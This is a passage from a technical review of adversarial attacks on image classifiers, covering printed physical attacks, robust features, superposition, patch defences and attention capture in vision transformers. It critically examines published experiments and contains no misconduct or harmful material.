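For the physical test, Wang and colleagues printed 100 of these images at 10 by 10 centimetres and photographed them with a phone. They did the same for four published attacks. TPA and Copy/Paste use patches, RFLA imitates reflected light, and CleanSheet adds a mild perturbation. The table shows how often each attack produced the target class. The last two columns are averages over the three networks that Wang and colleagues used to build the attacks.

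| Attack | ResNet-50, digital file | ResNet-50, photo from 10 cm | Three networks, 10 cm | Three networks, 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' attack | 100% | 87% | 83% | 74% |
| CleanSheet | 84% | 46% | 46% | 37% |
| RFLA | 87% | 44% | 45% | 34% |
| TPA | 88% | 41% | 45% | 36% |
| Copy/Paste | 88% | 37% | 41% | 30% |

The new attack lost the least success when printed. On ResNet-50, it kept 87% of its digital success, while the others kept 42% to 55%. Its advantage was smaller when the camera moved back from 10 to 20 centimetres. It kept 89% of its success, and the others kept 73% to 80%.

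On networks that the attack had not been built against, it withstood steep angles no better than its rivals. Its success rate fell by half, from 44% in the photographs from 10 centimetres to 22% at 45 degrees. TPA lost about the same share (10% to 5%) and Copy/Paste slightly less (14% to 8%). The attack still succeeded much more often than its rivals, but if robust features protected it from changes of viewpoint, it should have lost a smaller share. The experiment did not vary the lighting, and 20 centimetres is a short distance even for a small print.

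The comparison also doesn't isolate robust features as the cause. The five attacks differ in the size, position and coarseness of their changes and in how their designers optimised them. An autoencoder probably tends to produce smooth, large-scale changes, which survive blur whichever features they activate. Sharma and colleagues' digital tests suggest that defences based on adversarial training leave networks vulnerable mainly to coarse changes. Attacks on robust features may therefore often use coarse patterns too, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

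The planted features may also not be robust in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues defined. Their definition requires a feature to withstand the worst small change, whereas the objective above adds noise without searching for the worst case. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence of robustness with a digital test on adversarially trained networks. Their attack still succeeded more than half the time on average, as expected if it used features that such networks also rely on. But it can make larger changes to an image than adversarial training prepares a network for, so it might have succeeded without using those features.

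A fairer test would use two perturbations with the same contrast, coarseness and area, optimised over the same viewing conditions. One would imitate features from an ordinary network, and the other would imitate features from an adversarially trained network. If the second worked better when photographed, that would support the hypothesis.

### What the heatmaps of a swan show

Wang and colleagues support the hypothesis with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that most influence a class score. For a clean digital picture of a black swan, ResNet-50's heatmap was strongest on the feathers. After the researchers added random noise, it moved to the neck, head and beak. When they photographed the picture from several distances and angles, the heatmaps again covered mostly the same parts, and other networks gave similar maps. They take this as evidence that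 robust features lie in those regions and remain predictive in the physical world.

This is a reasonable observation about a swan, but weak evidence about attacks. It comes from very few images, and the photographs show an unattacked bird. A heatmap also shows where the influential pixels are, but not which feature the network computes from them. The neck has a curved outline, which is probably robust, and fine texture, which may not be. Finally, the heatmaps are correlational, since nobody removed the features in the neck region to see whether recognition in the photographs depended on them.

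### Patches made with an image generator

If physical attacks work through robust features, a person might be able to recognise what the attacks contain. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, tried to make patches with recognisable content. They adjusted the activations inside BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures, instead of adjusting the patch's pixels. BigGAN then turned those activations into a patch containing shapes and objects. They averaged over background images, positions and transformations, as Brown and colleagues had done for the toaster sticker.

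They also wanted "disguised" patches, which look like something other than the target class. To get these, they optimised the patches so that a second network scored them as realistic and a classifier confidently assigned them to a class other than the target. The aim was to help people see which unexpected features cause an error.

In digital tests, Casper and colleagues compared seven ways of making patches to attack ResNet-50. Each patch covered one sixteenth of the image. Adjusting pixels directly, as Brown and colleagues did, gave the least effective patches. Restricting patches to images that a generator can produce did not weaken them, and apparently helped the optimiser find stronger patterns.

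For the physical test, the researchers made 100 disguised patches, printed the ten that worked best digitally, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a pair of jeans. ResNet-50 had recognised every object without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, its mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, a drop of less than half from the digital tests. The standard deviation was 0.318. Because confidence cannot fall below zero, a spread this wide means that some patches worked very well in some scenes and others hardly worked. The 90 results are not independent, because each patch appears in nine of them. The experiment also did not systematically vary angle, distance or light.

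Wang and colleagues found a larger loss of success after printing for the attack they call Copy/Paste, which they credit to the same paper. Its success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 88% to 37%, the largest drop of the five attacks. They chose target classes at random, so they probably used generated patches rather than pictures of natural objects. If so, recognisable content did not make a patch any more robust to printing.

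### Why a picture of the target does not work

Casper and colleagues also tried using a photograph of the target class as the patch. In digital tests, this gave a mean confidence in the target class of just 0.0024, and using a crop from the centre of such a photograph gave 0.0018.

A photograph of a fly contains the fly's robust features by definition, yet pasting it beside another object hardly affects the model's output. The simplest version of the robust-feature account, in which having the right features in the picture is enough, does not easily explain this. Those features must also outweigh the features of the main object.

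Size is one likely reason for the failure. A patch that covers a sixteenth of the image is a quarter as wide, so the object inside it looks much smaller than in a typical training photograph. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by spreading the target's features over the real object and weakening the object's own features.

An optimised patch may instead succeed by exaggerating features, so that a small area contains more evidence for the target class than any real example does. It might also contain non-robust patterns that a person would not notice. The baseline cannot distinguish these possibilities. It is also not an entirely fair comparison, because the optimiser adapted the patches to many positions and backgrounds, while the photographs were not selected or adjusted in this way.

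Even when a patch is easy to recognise, what it depicts may have little to do with the target class and may not explain the model's error. *One Thing to Fool them All* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, shows this in a photograph of a printed patch that depicts an owl. ResNet-50 classified the patch alone as a great grey owl with 81% confidence, and a pair of jeans alone as jeans with 98%. With the patch beside the jeans, it predicted "loggerhead", a sea turtle, with 93% confidence.

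### The bee and the traffic light

Casper and colleagues recognised that a patch might work because of its recognisable content or because of what they call "hidden motifs", and that people cannot tell which by looking at it. They tested this with a "copy/paste attack", which replaces the patch with a picture of an ordinary object that has the same visible feature. Nobody has optimised the pixels of that picture, so it could contain the right hidden motif only by chance.

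Patches designed to turn bees into flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network tends to classify a bee as a fly when coloured balls are nearby. In a test of this idea, pasting a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee changed ResNet-50's output from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

This is better evidence than a heatmap because it tested a prediction about a feature by changing the image. It also shows that the effect depends on context. The patches that Casper and colleagues optimised to make traffic lights be classified as flies looked different from those that did the same for bees, so coloured circles are not a general signal for "fly". A physical patch that depends on the object beside it might fail next to a different one, even with the camera in the same place.

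It is less clear how often these copy/paste attacks work. For most of the class pairs they tried, Casper and colleagues chose from ten natural pictures. They pasted the chosen picture into 50 images and reported the six in which confidence in the target class rose most. These results show that a recognisable feature can cause the error in some images, but not that the original patches worked only through that feature. The tests were also entirely digital. A simple extension would have been to print the traffic light and photograph it beside a bee from different viewpoints, which would have shown whether the association holds when the viewpoint changes.

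### Finding natural attacks by reading a network's features

Other researchers have found copy/paste attacks by first examining a network's internal activations. One tool for this is an activation atlas, a map of pictures that represent common combinations of activations. In 2019, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* used an atlas to find a misleading association in a classifier. Because of this association, adding a picture of a baseball can change the classifier's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

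*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes such early attacks as simple proofs of concept designed by hand. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) automated the search with a method called SNAFUE, which makes synthetic adversarial patches and records the activations they produce in the target network. It then searches a collection of natural pictures for those that produce the most similar activations, and pastes them into other images. SNAFUE reproduced every successful copy/paste attack from earlier work without human help.

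SNAFUE relies on similarity between the features that synthetic patches and natural objects activate. If a patch and an object activate the same features, what researchers know about the network's response to the object under changing light and viewpoint might also apply to the patch, though this would need testing with a camera. Casper and colleagues list three earlier copy/paste studies, including the activation atlas, as not demonstrated in the physical world.

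A more recent method reads individual neurons in CLIP. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced how each neuron affects the image summary through later attention heads. For a given neuron, this effect is significant in under 2% of images and points in roughly the same direction each time. Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, they could approximate that direction $r$ as a weighted sum of a few text vectors:

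$$r\approx\sum_j \gamma_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j).$$

The texts $t_j$ with large weights $\gamma_j$ describe what the neuron responds to, and they are often unrelated to each other. Gandelsman and colleagues used these overlaps to find words that CLIP wrongly associates with a class. They used a language model to write scenes that combined those words with a different class, which was the correct label, and an image generator to draw them. Each image is a complete picture, such as a dog among misleading objects, with no pasted patch.

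CLIP had to assign each picture to one of two classes. On average, it classified 22.7% of the dog pictures as deer. For four other pairs, such as ships and trucks, it misclassified between 5.3% and 8%. When the pictures were made starting from randomly chosen neurons, it misclassified at most 1.3%. Reading the right neurons therefore helped predict CLIP's mistakes, though most of the predicted mistakes did not occur.

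Gandelsman and colleagues also generated pictures for the task of telling stop signs from yield signs, but they tested image files, not photographs of real scenes. Ordinary objects should be easier to reproduce physically than a computed pattern, because they don't require printing exact colours or fine detail. But whether the misleading association would survive a change of viewpoint may depend on why a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in the study, for instance, responds to both yachts and convertible cars.

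## Interference between features that share the same neurons

The CLIP neuron that responds to both yachts and convertible cars may reflect a shortage of neurons. A network can probably use far more properties of an image than it has neurons in a layer, and it may store them as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. This overlap is another possible explanation of adversarial examples, since an attack could switch on one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it.

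A neuron with several unrelated meanings does not prove superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that features can have entirely separate directions and still lie at an angle to the neurons, so one neuron responds to several of them.

### Overlapping directions

Suppose that a layer's activations $h$ are a sum of features,

$$h=\sum_i a_i f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and $a_i$ is its strength. A later layer can read feature $j$ by taking the dot product

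$$f_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j).$$

The term $a_j$ is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference from the others. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, so if a network stores more features than that in the layer, some of them must overlap. According to the survey, the squared overlaps between $d$ directions in $m$ dimensions add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the total is at least 400 across 9,900 ordered pairs, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.2.

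Overlap does little harm when few features are active at once. In an example from the survey, three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If one feature is active with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A rectifier sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But if all three are equally active, their directions cancel and $h$ is zero, as it would be if the image contained none of them.

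Networks can also learn negative biases that remove small positive interference. These protections work for ordinary images, in which most features are inactive, but an attacker can choose a combination of features that ordinary images never contain.

### Many weak activations or one strong one

Small activations of many features can add up to a false activation of another. Suppose a later layer treats the target feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.3. An attacker finds 20 unrelated features that each overlap with the target by 0.1, and activates each with strength 0.2. Each adds only 0.02 to the target's reading, but together they add 0.4, so the later layer treats the target as present even though it is not in the image.

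Suppose that printing and photographing the perturbation preserves only 60% of its contrast. If the activations shrink in proportion, the interference falls from 0.4 to 0.24 and the attack fails. With the same loss, a patch that directly activates the target feature with strength 1.0 still produces an activation of 0.6 and succeeds.

This suggests the hypothesis that fragile attacks work through many weak activations, while durable attacks strongly activate the target feature itself. The example is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the direct attack starts from a higher value. An interference attack that started at 1.0 would also fall to 0.6. Faint perturbations may fail in photographs simply because they can't lose much strength and still work.

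Changes that affect features unevenly could better distinguish the two kinds of attack. If a new camera angle removes six of the 20 weak activations, the total falls to 0.28 and the attack fails. But relying on many features can also make an attack more dependable. Suppose each feature, weak or strong, independently has a one-in-five chance of disappearing in any photograph. An attack through a single feature then fails in 20% of photographs. An attack through 30 weak features usually loses about six and keeps a total near 0.48, so it almost never fails. Expectation over transformation could select either kind of attack.

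### How a sparse autoencoder works

Testing such ideas requires knowing which features are active, and a real network does not come with a list of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover them from the activations. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a simple version:

$$z=\max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad h'=W_{\text{dec}}\,z .$$

The list $z$ gives the strength of each learned feature, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions. There are usually several times as many features as activations. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

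$$\lVert h-h'\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i| .$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, or how much of the original activations the SAE fails to reproduce. The sum penalises total activation, which pushes the SAE to represent each image with few features. L0 is the number of features with nonzero strength. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features, so its L0 is fixed in advance and only its reconstruction error is informative.

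Both measurements depend on the SAE as well as the network. Bereska and colleagues found that with a weak penalty, the number of features kept growing as they enlarged the SAE, because the larger SAE split single features into several.

SAEs may also miss what an attack changes, because researchers usually train them on ordinary images. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran a preliminary check of this on a version of CLIP in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They took images that CLIP classified correctly before an attack and wrongly after it, replaced the activations in one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the network continue. In layers 2, 5 and 8, the replacement corrected only 1% to 2% of the attacked images. In layer 11 it corrected 11%, but it also made CLIP misclassify 14% of the clean ones. The SAEs therefore preserved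 most of what caused the errors, though the one in layer 11 also lost information that mattered for ordinary images.

### Toy networks and ResNet18

The strongest claim for superposition comes from Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, who argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that it may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They first tested this in toy networks, where every feature is known. Each network receives 100 numbers, one per feature, compresses them into 20 dimensions and tries to reconstruct them:

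$$x'=\max(0,\;W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

A network whose features share neurons stores more of them when each is rarely present, because they interfere with each other less often. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, varying how often each feature appeared, from always to one time in ten. They then attacked each network with perturbations a tenth as long as an average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, and dipped only where networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The interference within such a pair is always negative, so the rectifier removes it.

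Gorton and Lewis also tested whether making toy networks more robust changes their superposition. Adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension, so superposition and robustness each affected the other. However, adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, perhaps because some arrangements of overlapping features are harder to exploit than others.

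Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they could test only whether robustness affects it. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, by how accurately SAEs reconstructed the model's activations. With the same number of active features, SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of the ordinary version, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A criticism in the survey is that they did not test other explanations for the lower error. Adversarial training might, for example, simplify activations in a way unrelated to superposition.

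They also counted active features in clean and attacked images:

| Part of ResNet18 | Clean images | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The jump from 126 to 351 in the last stage fits the explanation that iterative attacks work by activating many interfering features. But an SAE might need many features to approximate any unfamiliar activations. The count does not show how strong the extra features are or whether they overlap with the target class. Gorton and Lewis did not remove the extra features to see whether the network would recover.

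### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the overlaps between features predict the particular perturbation that an attack will find. In their artificial task, a network receives several numbers as evidence for each class and must choose the class with the largest total. The network compresses the numbers into a smaller hidden layer, $h=W_e x$, and computes each logit as $z_c=w_c\cdot h$. A perturbation $\delta$ raises the logit of class $k$ relative to class $j$ by

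$$(w_k-w_j)\cdot W_e\delta=\big(W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)\big)\cdot\delta ,$$

so the best perturbation of a given length points along $W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$. It changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and $w_k-w_j$. If every class had its own separate direction, the attack would change only the evidence for $j$ and $k$. When directions overlap, it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes.

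Iterative attacks found almost exactly this perturbation. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This match is weaker evidence for interference than it looks, because the formula is also the gradient of the difference between the two logits. An attack that follows gradients should therefore come close to it in any linear network, with or without overlap.

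The control experiments are better evidence. Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing which class actually had the largest total. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned a separate direction for each class, and all 1,000 attacks failed. With a two-dimensional hidden layer, accuracy under attacks of one fixed size fell from 100% with two classes to 88% with four, 75% with six and 56% with eight. When the researchers forced the network to give one class its own direction, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

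The overlaps also explained why attacks transferred between models in this task. Rotating all the directions in the hidden layer together leaves the overlaps unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best perturbation. When the features in the data tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, separately trained networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred. The transfer rate was 33% when features were linked only in pairs and 5% when they were independent.

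Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer just before the logits. For each successful attack, they estimated how strongly the pixel changes pushed each class's logit. They compared this with the overlap between that class's direction and the direction from the true class to the target class. They excluded the true and target classes, which would have inflated the correlation. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

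Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar trend. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, until the activations mostly occupied 6 dimensions instead of 29. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations do not show that overlap causes the errors. An attack that moves the hidden activations towards the target class must also change the logit of every class that overlaps with that movement, so the pattern in the other logits could be a side effect of the attack's success. A two-dimensional layer also gives the activations few other ways to move, which would by itself raise the correlation. The test is also extreme, since squeezing CIFAR-10 into two dimensions lowered accuracy on clean images from 89% to 59%.

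Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary. Their example without superposition is a small network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Its main features are at right angles to one another, yet small changes to its input still cause errors. Because researchers understand how the network adds, Stevinson and colleagues could build an attack by hand. To cause errors, this attack had to be only slightly larger than the best one an optimiser found, whereas random noise had to be about ten times as large.

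### Does adversarial training always reduce superposition?

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it in every network. Bereska and colleagues found that it does not. They calculated each SAE feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and from these shares an effective number of features,

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Fifty equally active features give $F=50$, and features that are rarely or weakly active add little. Adversarial training tended to lower $F$ in small networks or on harder tasks (by up to 60% with ten classes) and to raise it in large networks or on easy tasks (up to doubling it with two classes). In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, $F$ fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones.

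This seems to contradict Gorton and Lewis's results in the same type of network. But their ResNet18 models were trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to reduce features there. The two teams also used different measures, reconstruction error and the effective number of features. Both are rough substitutes for superposition, and neither measures how harmful the overlaps are.

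In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes an explanation for the reduction, using toy networks like those of Gorton and Lewis. Of the 100 features, Elimadi made 30 strong to represent robust features and 70 weak to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those levels. Adversarial training may therefore reduce superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space.

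The design made this result likely. With the published settings, the attack could change the input by roughly five to eight times the value of a typical weak feature, so the network could not rely on those features. Non-robust features in real images may not simply be weak. Some related evidence comes from a language model. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) found that an adversarially trained GPT-2 Small used 26% fewer SAE features on one task.

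### Superposition or non-robust features

The non-robust-feature account traces the weakness to faint patterns in the data that help predict the class, and the superposition account traces it to how a network arranges its features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with directions that affect the decision.

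Each account explains some experiments more easily than the other. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling result follows directly if the perturbations contain patterns that predict the class. Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one network but hardly any newly trained ones. Superposition explains this more easily, because separately trained networks can arrange their features differently.

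Other evidence does not distinguish between the two accounts. Under both, attacks should transfer between networks trained on similar data, and Elimadi's toy networks show that both could be true at once. According to the survey, controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but nobody has established how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

### Fragile attacks in front of a camera

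Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues tested photographs or varied the viewing conditions. However, one comparison with older work fits the hypothesis that fragile attacks depend on many weak activations. In the last stage of ResNet18, the one-step attack barely changed the number of active features, while the iterative attack nearly tripled it. When Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed their perturbations, the one-step perturbations survived better than the iterative ones.

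A camera may disrupt an attack more easily if the attack relies on hundreds of extra features deep in the network. But the two studies used different networks and attack settings, and in ResNet18's first convolution the one-step attack activated more extra features than the iterative one. Counting active features for the same perturbations before and after printing would be a fairer comparison.

The evidence applies even less to patches, because both teams limited the size of the perturbation. A patch can have any pixel values, so it might activate the target feature directly, or activate hundreds of overlapping features strongly enough that the attack still works if some of them are lost.

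## How a small patch comes to dominate the whole prediction

The toaster sticker covered only part of the photograph, yet VGG16 rated "toaster" far above "banana" even though the banana was plainly visible. Strong activations under the patch explain only part of this result. Because the rest of the picture still contains evidence for the true class, the network must also combine evidence in a way that lets one region outweigh all the others. Many convolutional networks do this by averaging over positions, and vision transformers do it through attention. Nearly all measurements of these processes come from patches pasted into image files.

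### Receptive fields and averaging

The receptive field of an activation is the set of input pixels that can affect it. It grows with depth because each filter combines neighbouring activations from the previous layer. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives the receptive field of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer as 483 by 483 pixels. The usual input is only 224 pixels wide, so the field covers the entire picture wherever its centre lies, and a patch in any corner can affect all 49 positions (7 by 7) in that layer.

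ResNet-50 averages over these positions and then computes the logits. Both steps are linear, so reversing their order gives the same result. Applying the last layer separately at each position $i$ gives a local logit $z_c^{(i)}$ for each class, and the final logit is the average:

$$z_c=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} z_c^{(i)} .$$

Suppose that without a sticker, the banana logit is 8 at each of 49 positions and the toaster logit is 0. A sticker then changes 4 positions, lowering the banana logit there to 0 and raising the toaster logit to $L$. The banana average falls to 7.35, and "toaster" wins only if $L$ exceeds 90. If the sticker changes 20 positions, the banana average falls to 4.73 and $L$ only has to exceed 11.6. A patch can therefore win by changing many positions or by producing very large values at a few, and averaging puts no limit on either.

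Xiang and colleagues measured both effects in ResNet-50, using patches covering 3% of the pixels. They tested on 5,000 ImageNet images, ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), and CIFAR-10.

| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean images | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions, patched images | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Wrong final predictions, patched images | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

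The patches changed the prediction at far more than 3% of positions in the map, but not at every position. On ImageNette, 44% of local predictions were still correct. Although the receptive fields span the picture, each activation depends much more on the pixels near the centre of its field, so a distant patch has little influence on it.

The size of the local logits accounted for much of the rest of the patch's effect. Xiang and colleagues found extremely large local logits for the wrong class in the patched ImageNet images. The experiment did not limit the patch's reach and the size of the logits separately, so it does not show how much of the error each one caused.

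Patches cause unusually strong activations early in the network. *LanCe* (2019) described these activations as abnormal and as overwhelming those from the rest of the image, and *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) uses this observation to detect patches. It marks the positions in the first convolutional layer where the total activation exceeds some fraction of the image's maximum, and groups them into clusters. It repeats this for a range of fractions, and a small network then uses the resulting curves to classify the image as containing a patch or not. The detector's accuracy was at least 96.64% for attacks on classifiers and 86.13% for attacks on object detectors.

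First-layer filters respond mostly to edges and colour contrasts, so dense contrast probably helps make a typical patch strong, though it may not be essential. Byrd Victorica and colleagues use many thresholds because an attacker could design a patch to get past a single known threshold.

### Small receptive fields and masking

If wide reach and large values make patches effective, limiting both should protect a network. Xiang and colleagues tested this with BagNet-17, a variant of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields are only 17 pixels wide. A patch of width $p$ can affect a window of at most $w$ by $w$ positions, where

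$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil ,$$

The number of positions a patch can affect depends on the patch's width, the width of each receptive field and the spacing between neighbouring fields. A patch covering 3% of a 224-by-224-pixel image is about 39 pixels wide. With fields 8 pixels apart, it can affect a square at most 7 positions wide, or 49 of the network's 676 positions.

To win from so few positions, the patch needs very large values, and these make it easy to find. For each class, the defence sets negative local logits to zero, finds the window with the largest total, and deletes it before adding up the rest. Suppose that the evidence for a wrong class totals $t$ outside the patch's window and $e$ inside it. The deleted window has a total $e'$ that is at least $e$, so the class keeps

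$$t+e-e'\le t .$$

No patch can raise a wrong class's score above what the untouched part of the picture contributes. An image is certified if the true class would still score highest with the patch in the worst possible place, which means that no patch of that size can change the prediction.

| Model | Accuracy on clean ImageNet images | Certified accuracy, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | none |
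| BagNet | 56.5% | none |
| BagNet with large values compressed | 49.5% | 3.1% |
| BagNet-17 with masking | 54.1% | 19.7% |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from the small receptive fields, and masking adds little to the loss. The loss is much smaller on the ten classes of ImageNette, where the masked network classified 94.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.6% for an undefended ResNet. Its certified accuracy was 83.0%, which is a minimum, since real attacks may also fail on images that the proof does not cover.

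The defence that only compresses large values did much worse, partly because it keeps the patch's contribution. Its training also differed, so masking alone does not explain the gap. A separate test suggests that ordinary recognition rarely needs large local values. When Xiang and colleagues limited ResNet-50's local logits to between 0 and 5, its accuracy on clean ImageNette images fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%.

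The certificate is unusually useful against physical attacks because the defender does not have to simulate a camera. It covers every possible set of pixel values inside the region, which includes every photograph of a printed patch at any angle or in any light, provided that the patch fits in the region and the rest of the picture stays the same.

### How one token can take most of the attention

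In a vision transformer, each attention head computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. With all the queries, keys and values stacked in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the calculation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V ,$$

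where $d_k$ is the length of a key. If one of 196 tokens has a matching score of 8 and the rest have 0, its share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+195}\approx 94\% .$$

The other 195 tokens share the remaining 6%. A patch covering one token could therefore replace most of what every other token receives.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* how one key can match queries from across a whole picture at once. In many trained transformers, the queries form one cluster and the keys form another some distance away. From the keys' position, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction, so moving one key that way improves its match with nearly all of them. Large learned weights amplify small changes, which makes the key easier to move. In the first layer of the classifier ViT-B, the largest amplification in the combined query and key weights was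 0.80 before training and 60.96 after it.

Lovisotto and colleagues extended the usual attack objective with a term that rewards a close match between the patch's key and the queries. They placed a 16-by-16-pixel patch, 0.5% of the image, in the top left corner or the centre of 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the accuracy that remained. DeiT-B is similar in design to ViT-B but was trained differently.

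| Model | Clean | Ordinary patch, corner | Attention patch, corner | Ordinary patch, centre | Attention patch, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – | 31.1% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 11.7% |

Placing the patch at the centre made a large difference to ResNet-50 but little to the transformers. The researchers optimised new patches for each position, so this result shows that an attacker can succeed from either place, but not that the same patch would work in both.

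The best evidence that attention capture causes errors comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. A patch optimised only to attract attention in the transformer's first layer cut the average precision of the ResNet-101 version from 54.4 on clean images to 2.1. When Lovisotto and colleagues replaced the one key that the patch targeted with the same key from the clean image, average precision recovered to 50.7, so nearly all the damage depended on that key.

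### Do ordinary patches work this way?

The same replacement barely helped against an ordinary patch on DETR, raising average precision only from 31.8 to 33.4. Patches trained with ordinary objectives, as most physical ones are, can evidently do serious damage without capturing attention through a single token.

Lovisotto and colleagues trace the difference to the gradient. When one token already has nearly all the attention, or nearly none, a small change in its score barely changes its share. In the transformers they examined, the gradient was typically about 20 times smaller through the attention shares than through the values, so an ordinary attack mostly changes the content that the patch's token passes on. The attack in *Patch-Fool* (2022) targets the shares directly but has the same problem. In Lovisotto and colleagues' comparison, the Patch-Fool objective reduced ViT-B's accuracy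 to 17.5%, while their own objective, which acts on the scores before the softmax, reduced it to 0.1%.

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that DeiT's attention largely ignores naturally corrupted squares but is easily drawn to adversarial ones, and that smoothing the attention makes the model more robust. Newer defences such as *STRAP-ViT* (2026) are based on the assumption that patches hijack attention. However, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, found that patches designed with methods for convolutional networks also fool transformers, though how well they work depends strongly on how the transformer was pre-trained. A patch evidently doesn't have to be designed to target attention to fool a model that uses it.

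Capturing attention also does not determine which wrong answer the model gives. A patch that draws attention away from a banana still needs values that supply evidence for "toaster". When Lovisotto and colleagues targeted one particular class, their extra term raised the success rate on ViT-B only from 42.7% to 43.6%, and on a higher-resolution version it lowered the rate from 23.8% to 22.4%.

### Limiting attention

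In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models that label every pixel of an image, a task that makes it easy to see how far a patch's influence spreads. They placed a patch in one corner, tried to make the model output a false map of the whole scene, and scored how closely the output matched that map, with 100 for a perfect match.

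Three of the models shared the same final stage but had different networks before it. The score was 5.9 for a convolutional network without attention, 20.8 for a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, and 79.2 for a transformer with global attention. These networks differ in other ways too, but results from two other models also suggest that global attention raises the score. A transformer with pooling in place of attention scored 9.6, and a convolutional network with global attention added scored 40.4.

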